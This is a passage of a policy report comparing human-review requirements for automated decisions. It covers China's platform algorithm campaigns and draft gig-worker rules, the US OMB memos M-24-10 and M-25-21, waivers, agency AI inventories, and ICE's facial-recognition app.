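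By early May, 14 platforms had made 63 changes and committed to 139 more, according to CAC figures in TechNode's *China orders major tech platforms to tighten algorithm rules* (2026). The travel site Qunar, for example, promised to curb higher prices for repeat customers and set up clearer feedback channels. The figures follow a first round of self-inspection by the companies (MLex's *Meituan, Didi, Alibaba platforms revamp algorithms under CAC campaign* (2026)).

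The largest recent penalty on a platform came from competition law. The market regulator fined Trip.com 5.2 billion yuan over its dominance of online hotel booking and, in September 2026, was investigating a unit of the delivery company Meituan, according to AsiaOne's *China investigates Meituan and Alibaba units for suspected antitrust violations* (2026). Such cases may lower prices or improve terms for many people at once, but they don't require companies to employ human reviewers.

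### How delivery platforms changed riders' schedules

Meituan and its rivals show how much this pressure can change. They give riders a deadline for each order, and a late delivery can cost the rider money. In late July 2026, an app in parts of Suzhou began recording the time riders spend at red lights and adding it to the deadline. In Xinhua's *From algorithms to social protection* (2026), a rider there said there was no longer any need to run red lights. Meituan, Taobao Flash Sale and JD Takeaway later promised trials in parts of Beijing.

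Regulators demanded action on working conditions in general, but the platforms chose many of the specific measures themselves:

| Change | Who required or chose it | Does a person review a rider's case? |
|---|---|---|
| Red-light time added to the deadline | A local pilot, then pledges by three platforms | No |
| No penalty for delays caused by extreme weather or abnormal road conditions | Introduced by Meituan and others | Not necessarily |
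| Forced log-off after 12 hours of deliveries | Introduced by Meituan | No |
| Explanations of how software assigns orders and sets pay | The 2022 rules require the basic principles; Meituan has held 11 rounds of disclosure | No |
| Hearing unions and workers' representatives before changing the rules | National guidelines of April 2026 | No, they discuss the rules for everyone |

Measures that platforms volunteer may not be entirely voluntary, since platforms have a strong reason to act before a regulator orders something stricter. In February 2026 the labour ministry and six other departments gave 16 platform and logistics companies formal guidance on their duties to workers (Xinhua's *China issues labor guidance for platform firms to protect workers' rights* (2026)). In the April guidelines, the central offices of the Communist Party and the government also told platforms to submit algorithms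 for review, according to Bloomberg's *China formalises labour rules for gig workers on online platforms* (2026).

The changes still seem useful. A rider who gets two extra minutes at a junction benefits on every trip, without having to know the law or file a complaint. But reports of their success come mainly from state media, the regulator and a researcher at Meituan's institute, and they include no figures on accidents or earnings before and after the changes.

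The 12-hour limit is unusual because it protects riders through a fully automated decision. Workers' Daily's *"防疲劳"机制实行一年，安全与增收如何兼顾？* (2026) describes a rider, Wan Denghui, whom the platform forced offline more than 200 times in a little over a year. Wan had worked long days because of money problems and now says he feels less tired. Experts quoted in the article want a more flexible limit, partly because fatigue is hard to measure. If the software counts the hours correctly, having a person approve each log-off would add little, but a rider might want someone to check the count.

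Changes to the general rules, such as extra time at red lights, don't help a rider with an individual dispute. 财经杂志's *困在算法里的8400万劳动者，将迎来权益保障新规* (2026) describes a rider in Henan province who accepted an order, found that the shop was open but did not take delivery orders, and cancelled. The platform fined the rider 50 yuan and rejected the appeal because the evidence did not show the shop's details. This rider needs someone to look at the evidence again and perhaps telephone the shop.

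### The draft rule on human review for platform workers

On 8 October 2026 the labour ministry published draft rules that would require this kind of attention. The rules would cover riders, drivers, livestreamers and others whose work a platform manages, even if they are not legally employees. They would exclude people who use a platform to run their own business. Southern Metropolis Daily's *外卖员、主播等权益新规* (2026) describes two duties that involve a person.

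First, a person would have to check the facts and the grounds before a platform stops sending a worker orders, bans the worker's account or demands a large sum in compensation. Software could decide alone only in a major emergency affecting public safety or the public interest, and a person would have to check the decision promptly afterwards. This is a human final decision, and the worker would not have to request it.

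The second duty is to review decisions on request. If a worker disputes pay, working hours, a performance rating or a ban, the platform would have to investigate, have a person reply within 48 hours, and correct the decision if the worker is right.

For platform workers, the draft would go well beyond Article 24, which doesn't specify what a company must do after a refusal. A clerk who only clicked "confirm" on a list of proposed bans would not be checking the facts. The duty to correct mistakes implies that someone at the platform has the authority to reverse a decision. The draft is less clear about how much training reviewers would need or how much time they would have for each case. The 48-hour limit would help a banned rider who is losing income, but it could lead a busy platform to send quick, standard replies.

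The rider in Henan would probably have to rely on the second duty, since 50 yuan is hardly a large sum. Southern Metropolis Daily's *首部新就业形态保障规章征求意见，能否让骑手走出算法困境？* (2026) reports workers' complaints that AI automatically rejects their appeals. A human reply would end that, but an employee could still reject the appeal for the same reason. Scholars quoted in the article want more detailed standards, for example on when a worker may turn down an order without penalty and how to correct a wrongly calculated distance. The employee would then have something other than the platform's own rules to apply.

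China's draft gig worker rules would be enforced through penalties in existing laws, according to Sixth Tone's *China Drafts Landmark Gig Worker Labor Rights Rules* (2026). That works for unpaid wages, because the law already defines what an employer owes, but it is less clear which penalty fits a platform that pays a worker correctly but lets software impose a ban. The draft also has the cyberspace authorities supervise algorithms, so a banned rider's complaint could involve both them and the labour authorities. Analysts expect enforcement difficulties and financial pressures to limit the rules' effect (CNA's *No easy gig*, 2026). The rules were still a draft when public comment closed on 8 November 2026.

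### Quick changes and unused rights

The main arguments for campaigns are their speed and reach. The CAC got 63 changes from 14 platforms in about three months, while a lawsuit over one fine could take longer and help only one rider. Few people would sue over 50 yuan. Campaigns also suit problems that affect everyone in the same way, such as a deadline set without allowing for traffic lights. Fixing that deadline would be better than reviewing thousands of late deliveries one by one.

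Critics can point out that a campaign gives individuals nothing to enforce. If a platform quietly drops one of its 139 commitments, a rider may have no claim against it and must rely on the regulator to notice. Wang reads the many warnings and few fines as a sign of cautious regulation, and suggests that large platforms escape penalties partly because they influence local governments. Wang recommends that China learn from European experience with automated decisions.

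Fieldwork with drivers supports part of this criticism. In *新就业形态健康发展视域下平台劳动控制的政治经济学分析*, 刘, 张 and 周 (2026) studied ride-hailing and taxi drivers in Beijing and three other cities. They found that ride-hailing drivers commonly work in ways meant to maintain their account's standing with the platform, a practice called *yanghao*, or "nurturing the account". The researchers also see a gap between official rules and what platforms do. Their study suggests that many drivers still organise their work around scores they can't easily question. However, it covers only four cities and doesn't compare conditions before and after a campaign, so it can't show that the campaigns failed.

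Chinese regulators have made platforms correct rules that were unfair to everyone. They have done much less for people to whom a reasonable rule was wrongly applied, and human review is best suited to those cases.

### Disputes in court

Courts could fill this gap, but their best-known recent rulings mostly concern other questions. In a guiding case from the Supreme People's Court, a company made a rider say on camera, "I want to become a sole trader", and an outsourcing firm then signed the rider up as an independent contractor. After the rider was injured, arbitrators rejected the rider's claim to be an employee. The court held that registering as a sole trader does not rule out an employment relationship if the company exercises controlling management over the work. The ruling can help riders claim employee protections, but it did not require the platform to have a person reconsider any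 decision.

Users have won cases about data. According to Dai, the Beijing Internet Court published a ruling in November 2025 against two affiliated apps that had automatically shared users' profiles and social contacts. The court required separate consent for the sharing and held both companies liable for damages. Consent is easier to judge than a significant effect under Article 24, because a company either asked for it or did not. Consumers who sue over higher prices for loyal customers still rarely win, and no prominent ruling appears to have required human review of a platform's account ban or price.

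Wang Xixin knows of no lawsuit by a citizen against the Chinese government over an automated decision. That claim doesn't cover disputes with platforms or complaints made outside court. Wang lists public health, policing and financial regulation among the areas where Chinese authorities use automation, and notes that nobody has studied its extent systematically, so the lack of known lawsuits doesn't mean that such decisions are rare.

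## The US federal rules of 2024 and 2025

The main federal mandates in the United States bind the government itself, unlike China's draft rules for platform workers, which would bind private companies. They are memoranda to agency heads from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises federal agencies' budgets and management. The Biden administration issued the first, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10), on 28 March 2024. The Trump administration replaced it on 3 April 2025 with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21).

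### How a memorandum binds an agency

OMB can write such rules because Congress directed it, in the AI in Government Act of 2020 and the Advancing American AI Act of 2022, to issue guidance on how agencies use AI. After OMB published a draft in November 2023, one commenter doubted that it could order agencies to stop using AI that broke the rules. *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), OMB's reply to the public comments, cites the two acts and OMB's older power to set binding policies on agencies' information technology.

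Each memo includes a note that it governs only agencies' own use of AI and creates no rights for the public. So if an agency refuses someone's benefit claim, that person can't sue on the ground that the agency ignored the memo. Other law still applies, including the right to a hearing under *Goldberg v. Kelly* and any right of appeal in the statute that created the benefit.

Agencies answer to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Some commenters wanted agencies' budgets to depend on compliance, but OMB declined to commit to that in advance. The strongest consequence in either memo is that an agency must stop using a system that does not comply, and the agency itself is normally the first to judge whether a system complies.

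Both memos cover nearly the whole executive branch, including independent regulators, but not AI in national security systems. Intelligence agencies do not have to follow the risk management practices. The rules do not apply to state agencies, even when they run federally funded programs, as many welfare offices do. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, criticised the 2024 memo for this.

The definition of AI also limits which systems the rules cover. It includes any system that learns from data, however simple, but excludes software that only follows rules people wrote. A fraud model trained on old cases is covered, while a checklist that adds ten points for a recent change of address is not, even if both flag the same claimant. Canada's directive could cover both, because it applies to any technology that assists or replaces an official's judgment.

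### Rights-impacting AI in the 2024 memo

M-24-10 placed its strictest duties on *rights-impacting AI*. A system belonged to this class if its output served as "a principal basis" for a decision or action about a specific person or organisation, with a legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect on:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy;
- equal opportunities, for example in housing, credit or employment;
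- access to critical government resources or services.

A second class, *safety-impacting AI*, covered dangers to life, the environment, infrastructure and strategic assets, and carried fewer duties.

OMB added a list of uses that agencies had to presume were rights-impacting, including deciding who is eligible for benefits, detecting benefit fraud, screening job applicants, assessing the risk posed by immigrants, choosing whom to audit and making recommendations about child custody. For the presumption to apply, the AI only had to control or "significantly influence" the outcome. This material influence test was looser than the definition, so an agency could not avoid the presumption just by having an employee sign each decision.

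An agency could still rebut the presumption that a listed system met the definition. Its chief AI officer, a post the memo required every agency to fill, could apply the principal basis test and find that the system did not. The officer needed a documented risk assessment of that system in its context, could not delegate the decision, and had to report it to OMB within 30 days.

*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) traces much of this scheme to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a 2022 White House paper. The Blueprint was meant to cover any system with the potential to "meaningfully impact" people's rights, opportunities or access to services, so the principal basis test was already narrower than the Blueprint's intended scope.

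### What the 2024 memo required of people

Five of the duties for rights-impacting AI concerned human review or helped people to obtain it:

- **Training.** Operators had to learn to interpret the system's output and to resist *automation bias*, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion and overlook evidence against it.
- **Oversight.** The agency had to identify the decisions that AI could not make without additional human oversight, intervention and accountability.
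- **Notice.** The agency had to tell people when its use of AI led to an adverse decision about them, how to contact the agency and whether they could appeal.
- **Human consideration.** People who contested the AI's effect on them were to get timely consideration by a person and, if appropriate, a remedy.
- **Opting out.** People were to have a convenient way to choose a human alternative to the AI.

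The memo combined a general duty of oversight with review on request and something close to a right to refuse the use of AI. The opt-out was broader than the rights in South African, Kenyan and Chinese law because it did not depend on full automation. A claimant could ask an agency to handle a case without the AI even if an employee would have made the final decision. The memo did not generally require a person to make the final decision, and each agency chose which decisions needed one.

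The last two duties applied only "where practicable". Agencies did not have to offer an opt-out from AI used solely against fraud, cyberattacks or crime. A chief AI officer could also waive the opt-out requirement if the human alternative would be less fair or would cause the agency undue hardship. If no appeal was possible, the agency had to create another form of human oversight.

The memo dealt seriously with only one of the four criteria for adequate review, which was training. It implied that employees had authority to intervene, but set no standard for how long they should spend on a case or which documents they should see.

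Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to comply or stop using the system, although OMB could grant an extension of up to a year. The Trump administration replaced the memo in April 2025.

### What changed in April 2025

President Trump revoked the executive order behind much of M-24-10 in January 2025, and a second order gave OMB 60 days to revise the memo. Friedler and Selbst found that the revised memo, M-25-21, kept much of the original, including its definition of AI, the chief AI officers, the public inventories of AI uses and the duty to stop using systems that do not comply. The revision cut the text from about 14,700 words to 9,700.

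The two classes became one, *high-impact AI*. A system is high-impact if its output serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights, opportunities, access to critical services, health and safety, infrastructure or strategic assets. Agencies must follow seven minimum practices for every such system:

1. test it before use;
2. complete an impact assessment;
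3. monitor its performance and any harm it causes;
4. train the people who operate it;
5. ensure human oversight, intervention and accountability;
6. offer human review and appeals;
7. collect feedback from users and the public.

The parts that concern human review changed as follows:

| Duty | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator training | Periodic, specific to the system, and aimed partly at automation bias | Periodic and specific to the system | Slightly weaker |
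| Human oversight | Agency identifies decisions that AI may not make without it | Oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases" | Kept, but vaguer |
| Notice of an adverse decision | Yes, for rights-impacting AI | No | Dropped |
| Human review and appeal | Where practicable, with other human oversight if no appeal is possible | When appropriate, with no stated substitute | Mostly kept |
| Opting out in favour of a person | Where practicable, with exceptions | Only in pilots, when possible | Dropped for systems in regular use |
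| Human review of the system itself | At least once a year | Periodic, where feasible | Weaker |

The 2025 memo's clause on individual review is arguably firmer than the 2024 version. When appropriate, agencies "must ensure" that anyone subject to a decision made with AI can get a prompt review by a person and appeal the decision's harmful effects. The clause now covers decisions about safety as well as rights. Both memos let agencies use an existing appeals process, which is sensible if the process works.

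The loss of notice does more damage. A claimant may still receive a refusal letter under some other law, but M-25-21 doesn't require the letter to mention AI. The claimant might then appeal over a missing document without knowing that the agency examined the file because of a score. The public inventory can show that the agency uses the software, but not that it affected this claim.

M-25-21 also exempts a pilot from the minimum practices if it is limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies it. The agency must still apply the practices where practicable and let people opt in or out when possible. M-24-10 had no such exemption for testing in real-world conditions. Canada's directive also covers pilots that affect real applicants.

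The official who accepts the system's risks must now sign the impact assessment, after seeing any concerns from an independent reviewer inside the agency. If the system later goes wrong, investigators will be able to identify who accepted the risks.

### Waivers and the duty to stop

A *waiver* is an official's recorded decision to exempt a system from a required safeguard. The test is almost identical in the two memos. A chief AI officer may waive a safeguard for a specific system after finding, based on a written risk assessment, that following it would either increase risks to safety or rights overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

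The second ground is quite broad. An agency with a large backlog could argue that giving every claimant a human review would halt its work, and an officer of the same agency decides whether that is true.

Some commenters on the 2023 draft wanted waivers to be time-limited or eliminated. OMB kept waivers but required chief AI officers to certify each one every year and publish a summary with the reasons. M-25-21 keeps both requirements, and officers must still report each waiver to OMB within 30 days. Canada's guide to exceptions from its directive includes no comparable duty to publish them.

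Agencies can add their own rules and waive those too. In October 2026, FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026) reported that the Department of Homeland Security had let its chief AI officer waive any requirement in its AI directive, including bans on particular uses. Experts objected. A department's policy should not be able to loosen OMB's test for waiving the seven practices, but that test doesn't apply to bans that exist only in the department's own directive.

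If a high-impact system does not meet the minimum practices, an agency without a waiver must stop using the part of the system that relies on AI. Friedler and Selbst contrast this with Canada's questionnaire, where a department can trade one kind of risk or safeguard against another to reach a lower impact level. A US agency can't make up for the lack of an appeals process by testing its software more thoroughly.

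### A fraud score under both memos

Suppose a federal agency that pays disability benefits uses software trained on past fraud cases to score each claim from 0 to 100. If a claim scores above 80, the agency pauses payment and sends the file to an investigator, who decides whether to refuse the claim. One claim scores 91 because the claimant and two other people have used the same bank account, which belongs to a relative who helps all three with their money.

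Under M-24-10, the agency had to presume that the software was rights-impacting, because fraud detection was on the memo's list of such uses and the score significantly influenced the outcome. Unless the chief AI officer rebutted the presumption, the agency would have had to train the investigator to guard against automation bias and decide whether the software could pause a payment without a person's approval. After a refusal, it would have had to tell the claimant that AI had contributed, although it could delay the notice during an active investigation. The claimant could then have explained the bank account to a person on appeal.

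The claimant could not have insisted on opting out, because there is an exception for software used solely against fraud. The exception would probably not have applied if the agency had also used the score to decide how much evidence honest claimants must provide.

Fraud detection is also on the list in M-25-21. If the agency treats the software as high-impact, it must train the investigator, provide suitable oversight and give the claimant access to human review when appropriate. It no longer has to disclose that AI played a part, which could make it much harder for the claimant to find out that the shared account was the problem. The end of the general opt-out doesn't affect this claimant, who never had one.

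### When an employee signs the decision

The agency might instead conclude that the software is not high-impact, because the investigator makes the decision and the score is only a reason to look at the file. None of the seven practices would then be compulsory.

The 2025 text makes it easier for an agency to argue that a listed use of AI is not covered. The list in M-24-10 applied to AI that significantly influenced an outcome, but the list in M-25-21 applies only to AI "that serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action. That test is also the main part of the definition of high-impact AI, so the presumption that listed uses are high-impact has little effect, because an agency must apply the test before it can rely on the presumption. OMB adds in a footnote that AI can be part of the process in a listed area without being high-impact, if its output is not a principal basis for the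 decision.

An investigator's signature alone should not take a system out of the high-impact category, because M-25-21 expressly allows a system to be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight". The test also refers to *a* principal basis, so a decision could have more than one, such as a score and an investigator's interview.

The better approach is to look at each step separately. The score alone decides whose payment the agency pauses, and a pause can have a material effect on someone who lives on the benefit. So the software is very likely a principal basis for that action, whatever happens later. Allocating a file in this case stops the payment, even though the agency might argue that the score merely allocates files, as the British Home Office did about its visa tool.

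Whether the score is a principal basis for the refusal depends on what investigators do. If they spend five minutes on each file and uphold 98 of every 100 flags, it probably is. If they interview claimants, check bank records and clear half the flags, the agency has a reasonable case that it isn't. Neither memo defines "principal basis" or requires agencies to collect these figures before deciding.

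M-25-21 also loosens the procedure for claiming that a listed use is not high-impact. "An appropriate agency official" can make the determination and notify the chief AI officer in writing, and OMB can see it on request. The chief AI officer can reverse it, and the agency must publish a summary with its reasons. But the official doesn't need the risk assessment that M-24-10 required, so a determination is easier to obtain than a waiver. It also exempts the use from all seven practices at once.

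OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies certify that they have certain uses of off-the-shelf commercial AI instead of listing each one. They must still list every high-impact use individually, so a finding that a commercial tool is not high-impact could remove its separate entry from the public inventory.

In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, read the rules narrowly in a memo on using AI to recruit staff. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), OPM considered that AI which supports the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the category that needs extra risk management. Yet pre-employment screening is on the list in M-25-21. The two positions are compatible only if the AI's output is not a principal basis for rejecting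 anyone. That may be true of a tool that summarises applications, but it is doubtful for one that ranks them when a manager reads only the top 20.

The reading could affect many applicants. Robles (2026) reports in *OPM memo pushes agencies to speed up hiring with AI* that OPM is exploring new AI tools for USAJOBS, the government's recruitment site, and for the software that agencies use to handle applications.

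### The case for the simpler scheme

The administration argued mainly that the old rules slowed agencies down. Lynne Parker of the White House science office said the revised memos would "remove unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions", and Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed bureaucracy and outdated purchasing for agencies' slow adoption of AI (White House, 2025). Delay also hurts the public, because if software can approve straightforward disability claims in a day, an agency that spends a year on paperwork before using it keeps people waiting longer for their money.

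Some of the cuts are easy to defend. M-24-10 included the same long paragraph on health care in both its lists, and an agency whose software affected both rights and safety had to work through two sets of duties. Friedler and Selbst point out that the first memo had to explain to agencies how to assess AI, so the second may not have needed as much detail. The opt-out had so many exceptions that its practical value is uncertain, and running a parallel process without AI could be expensive for an agency that had reorganised its work around the software.

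These arguments apply less strongly to notice. Agencies already write to people whose claims they refuse, and adding a sentence about the use of AI would cost little. In 2024, OMB rejected more detailed notice requirements because government decisions vary too much for one format, but it kept the basic duty to give notice.

Friedler and Selbst see the removal of notice and opt-out as a shift from individual rights and redress to managing risk across a whole system. They also criticise the weaker duties on discrimination. M-24-10 required agencies to reduce disparities that led to unlawful discrimination or "harmful bias", while M-25-21 requires only "appropriate mitigations" for problems such as possible violations of civil rights law. Friedler worked on both the Blueprint and the 2024 memo, so she is not a neutral judge of their replacement, but a comparison of the two memos confirms the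 deletions.

The chief AI officer's duties are also in some tension, because the same person must promote AI throughout the agency and decide whether to waive a safeguard for an AI project. Officers had both duties under M-24-10 too, but a White House fact sheet quoted by MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, recast them as "change agents and AI advocates". This emphasis on promotion makes it more important that someone outside the agency checks the waivers.

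### Whether OMB has replaced the memo

M-25-21 still appears to be in force in December 2026. The White House list of OMB memoranda showed no replacement up to early March 2026, and OPM was still applying the distinction between high-impact and other AI in August 2026.

M-25-22, a companion memo to M-25-21 from April 2025, requires contracts to ensure that high-impact systems comply with the minimum practices. Agencies had until April 2026, a year after M-25-21 was issued, to document that they had put its seven practices in place. In December 2025, OMB told agencies in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* to include its "Unbiased AI Principles" in contracts for large language models. Agencies had to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026 and give staff a way to report outputs that violate the principles. The December memo lapses after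 two years unless OMB decides otherwise. It concerns what vendors supply, so it doesn't restore the notice and opt-out that M-25-21 removed.

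## The April 2026 deadline for US agencies

US agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the seven minimum practices to their high-impact AI or stop using it. Some met the deadline, some moved systems out of the high-impact category, and several large departments published no update in time. Nearly all the public evidence comes from the agencies' own inventories of their AI.

### What the inventories can show about human review

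OMB's reporting guidance requires agencies to answer nine questions on risk management for every high-impact use in full operation. The questions cover testing, the impact assessment, potential impacts, independent review, monitoring, operator training, fail-safes, appeals and feedback. Agencies describe the potential impacts in their own words and answer the other questions by choosing from a list.

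The inventory questions don't cover whether a person checks the AI's output before it affects someone. The question on fail-safes comes closest, but software that shuts itself down might also count as a fail-safe. Readers therefore can't tell from the inventories how many high-impact uses have human oversight, and the answers on training, fail-safes and appeals are the nearest substitutes.

OMB combines the agencies' inventories in one file, which covers 3,611 uses at 41 agencies, 445 of them high-impact. A website called *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* has counted the answers for those 445:

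| Safeguard | Established | In progress | Not applicable | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator training | 45 | 82 | 0 | 318 |
| Fail-safe | 37 | 81 | 10 | 317 |
| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |

Agencies report an appeal process for fewer than 4% of the 445 uses, but this figure exaggerates the problem because the 445 include pilots and systems still in development, for which agencies did not have to answer the question about appeals. Of the 128 uses for which agencies did answer, one in eight had an appeal process in place.

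The file also seems to miss some of the work that agencies did for the deadline. According to Government Executive (2026), it was last updated on 14 April. By then the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had reported compliance for 90 uses, yet the file shows completed testing for only 45 across the whole government, so it probably leaves out the VA's new answers. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), which covers only high-impact uses in operation, gives a fairer measure of the position before the deadline. It found that more than 85% of these uses lacked some of the required information.

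### What agencies did by the deadline

Reporters asked 28 agencies in April how they had complied. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* compares the replies with the agencies' inventories:

| Agency | What it did | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the nine fields for 90 deployed uses; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment | Nothing in the nine fields |
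| Labor | Reported all the safeguards for its one high-impact use, which removes personal information from records | Nothing in the nine fields |
| NASA | Told reporters its one high-impact use had proper safeguards | Inventory showed unfinished monitoring and no completed independent review |
| State | Retired one of its three high-impact uses | No information on appeals for the other two |
| Energy | Reclassified two Microsoft Copilot assistants as not high-impact | Reasons for the change |
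| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Reclassified a records management system as not high-impact | Its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Transportation, Commerce | Posted no update and did not reply | Compliance for all their high-impact uses |

Justice and Homeland Security matter most in the last row because they account for 169 of the 445 high-impact uses and do much of the government's law enforcement. The General Services Administration had published an inventory without risk categories, so readers couldn't tell which of its uses the deadline affected.

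The deadline probably caused some agencies to stop using AI that did not meet the standards. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every such use. VA staff could also have stopped using the systems affected by the department's four changes, but the inventory would look the same if the VA had only changed the label.

Agencies can also have legitimate reasons to reclassify a tool. Energy may have been too cautious when it called the two tools high-impact, since an office assistant such as Copilot mostly drafts and summarises text. The EPA has continued to revise its entries, and its *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) lists versions dated 7 April and 4 May.

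Other downgrades deserve more suspicion. Brookings matched more than 1,000 AI uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found 32 that had lost their higher-risk label, including nine that the Justice Department uses for law enforcement. Another 175 kept the label and eight gained it. Agencies justified more than half of the downgrades by saying that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

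### Exemptions without waivers

Agencies have used that argument widely. The combined file lists 110 uses that OMB presumes to be high-impact but that the agency decided were not, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. In January 2026, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) alone had 46 active uses of this kind, nearly as many as the 51 it accepted as high-impact.

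FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) describes one of the 46. ELITE, a tool from Palantir, helps immigration officers extract information from records such as warrants. DHS argued that ELITE only produces standardised addresses, which are not a principal basis for any action. This may be correct if officers use it to tidy an address they already have, but it is much less convincing if the tool's output determines whose home they visit.

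Sorelle Friedler, who worked on the 2024 memo, told FedScoop that officials can find it very hard to tell whether AI is a principal basis for a decision. She thinks it would be easier to ask whether AI is part of the process at all. Her test would resemble the broader trigger in Canada's directive.

Formal waivers, by contrast, are rare. FedScoop identified one in its April survey. The Department of Energy waived the independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, though it also classifies the tool as not high-impact and so apparently didn't need the waiver. Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, found that the Labor Department and a small criminal justice agency expected to grant none, and that DHS had not disclosed whether it had any.

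A low number of waivers is weak evidence of compliance, because an agency can avoid the practices more easily by deciding that a system isn't high-impact than by issuing a waiver. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, expects waivers to become more common as agencies refine their approach.

### Homeland Security's late update

DHS updated its inventory in July 2026, more than three months after the deadline. It had operated under a partial government shutdown for over 50 days by the time of the April survey, which may explain some of the delay, but agencies had known the date for a year. The department had now filled in most of the missing safeguard fields. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) also found changes that left the public with less information:

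- Customs and Border Protection (CBP) decided that an identity tool for travellers was not high-impact. It gave no reason in the inventory and erased the safeguard answers it had previously provided.
- Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a licence plate reader back to pilot status, which can exempt it from the full practices, and deleted its answers. The tool had been in operation since September 2025.
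- ICE listed a translation tool for immigration interviews as deployed since June 2025. The previous inventory had it in pre-deployment.
- The Transportation Security Administration marked an appeal process as "not applicable" for a new high-impact screening tool.

The translation tool is the clearest example of an important error in an inventory. A mistranslated answer could harm someone's immigration case, but until July nothing in the public record indicated that ICE was using the software in interviews.

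ICE also retired two high-impact tools. One was the Hurricane Score, which since 2019 had rated people from one to five on how likely they were to evade the authorities while their cases were pending. The other scored job applicants' résumés. ICE gave no reason for retiring them. It may have done so because of the deadline, or because the tools worked badly.

### Mobile Fortify and the officer in the street

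Mobile Fortify is a phone app that ICE officers have used since May 2025 to identify people they stop. ICE classifies it as high-impact, so the practices apply.

The officer uses the phone to capture someone's face, fingerprints or identity document. The app sends the images to CBP, whose systems compare them with government records. According to DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory*, the officer then sees "possible matches with associated biographic information". Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reported that the databases hold more than 1.2 billion face images.

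A *Wall Street Journal* reporter watched officers use the app on two Guatemalan men whom a state trooper had stopped in Florida. It showed that one had previously received a notice to appear in court, according to MEAWW's *ICE turns to Border Patrol's mobile facial recognition tech*. Such a result can influence what officers do next, even though the app doesn't order an arrest.

People cannot decline the scan, and DHS keeps the photographs, including those of US citizens, for 15 years, according to an internal DHS document cited in 404 Media's *You Can't Refuse to Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App*.

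An officer takes part in every case, so a mandate that covered only fully automated decisions would probably not apply. But the officer may not really review the match. A careful officer could question the person, examine their documents and check the details against another database before relying on the result. However, a leaked email quoted by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* told officers to use the app on people "whose identity ICE officers do not know", so they may have little to compare a match with and not much time to find out more.

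They may also lack the authority to disagree. The privacy organisation EPIC (2025) objected in a coalition letter that ICE treats a match as definitive, and cited a case in which a US citizen was mistakenly judged deportable. If officers must accept the match, they are not reviewing it. A later appeal could correct the record or prevent a deportation, but not undo time already spent in detention.

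The app's January 2026 inventory entry lists every safeguard as "in progress", eight months after ICE began using the app. ICE had not finished the testing that was supposed to come before deployment, or set up an appeal process or a fail-safe. It had not identified the app's potential impacts because it planned to do that in the impact assessment, which was also unfinished. Under operator training, the entry repeats the answer about monitoring protocols, apparently by mistake.

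In January, none of this breached the April deadline. But ICE was still using Mobile Fortify in April, and DHS published no update until July. ICE may have finished the work on time, but nobody outside the government could check this between April and July.

Cox (2026), in *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*, reported that ICE planned to offer a face recognition app to potentially more than a thousand other agencies. Anderson (2026), in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*, found that some local forces already had it. The OMB memo binds ICE but not local police, so a local officer's review of a match may depend on state law and any conditions ICE attaches to the app.

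Privacy law was another possible check. DHS policy normally requires a full privacy impact assessment for an app that collects biometric data. Biometric Update's *ICE's use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper-thin oversight* reports that officials relied on a shorter preliminary analysis instead. In February 2026, the department's inspector general announced an audit of biometric data, according to a letter to two senators (DHS OIG, 2026). The audit's title refers to data security, so the audit may not examine how officers use biometric matches.

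### What a completed field proves

A completed field shows that an agency has made a public statement about its system, which auditors and reporters can compare with other evidence, as FedScoop did with NASA's. But a "yes" on operator training could mean a week's course or a short video. A "yes" on an appeal process doesn't show that people know AI affected their case, that anyone has appealed, or that a reviewer has ever changed a result.

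An answer can also become outdated. In October 2026 an IT official at the Department of Agriculture said cuts made keeping a person in the loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). An agency could train every operator and then lose so many that the rest have no time to check the output. This would not show up in the nine fields, because none covers staffing or the time spent on each case.

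Audits go further, although recent ones have focused more on records and classification than on human review. In September 2026 the Treasury's inspector general for tax found that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) inconsistently tracked data quality checks for high-impact models (FedScoop, *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*, 2026). The IRS had hundreds of AI uses and had not yet assessed the risks of some, according to Cohn's *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (2026).

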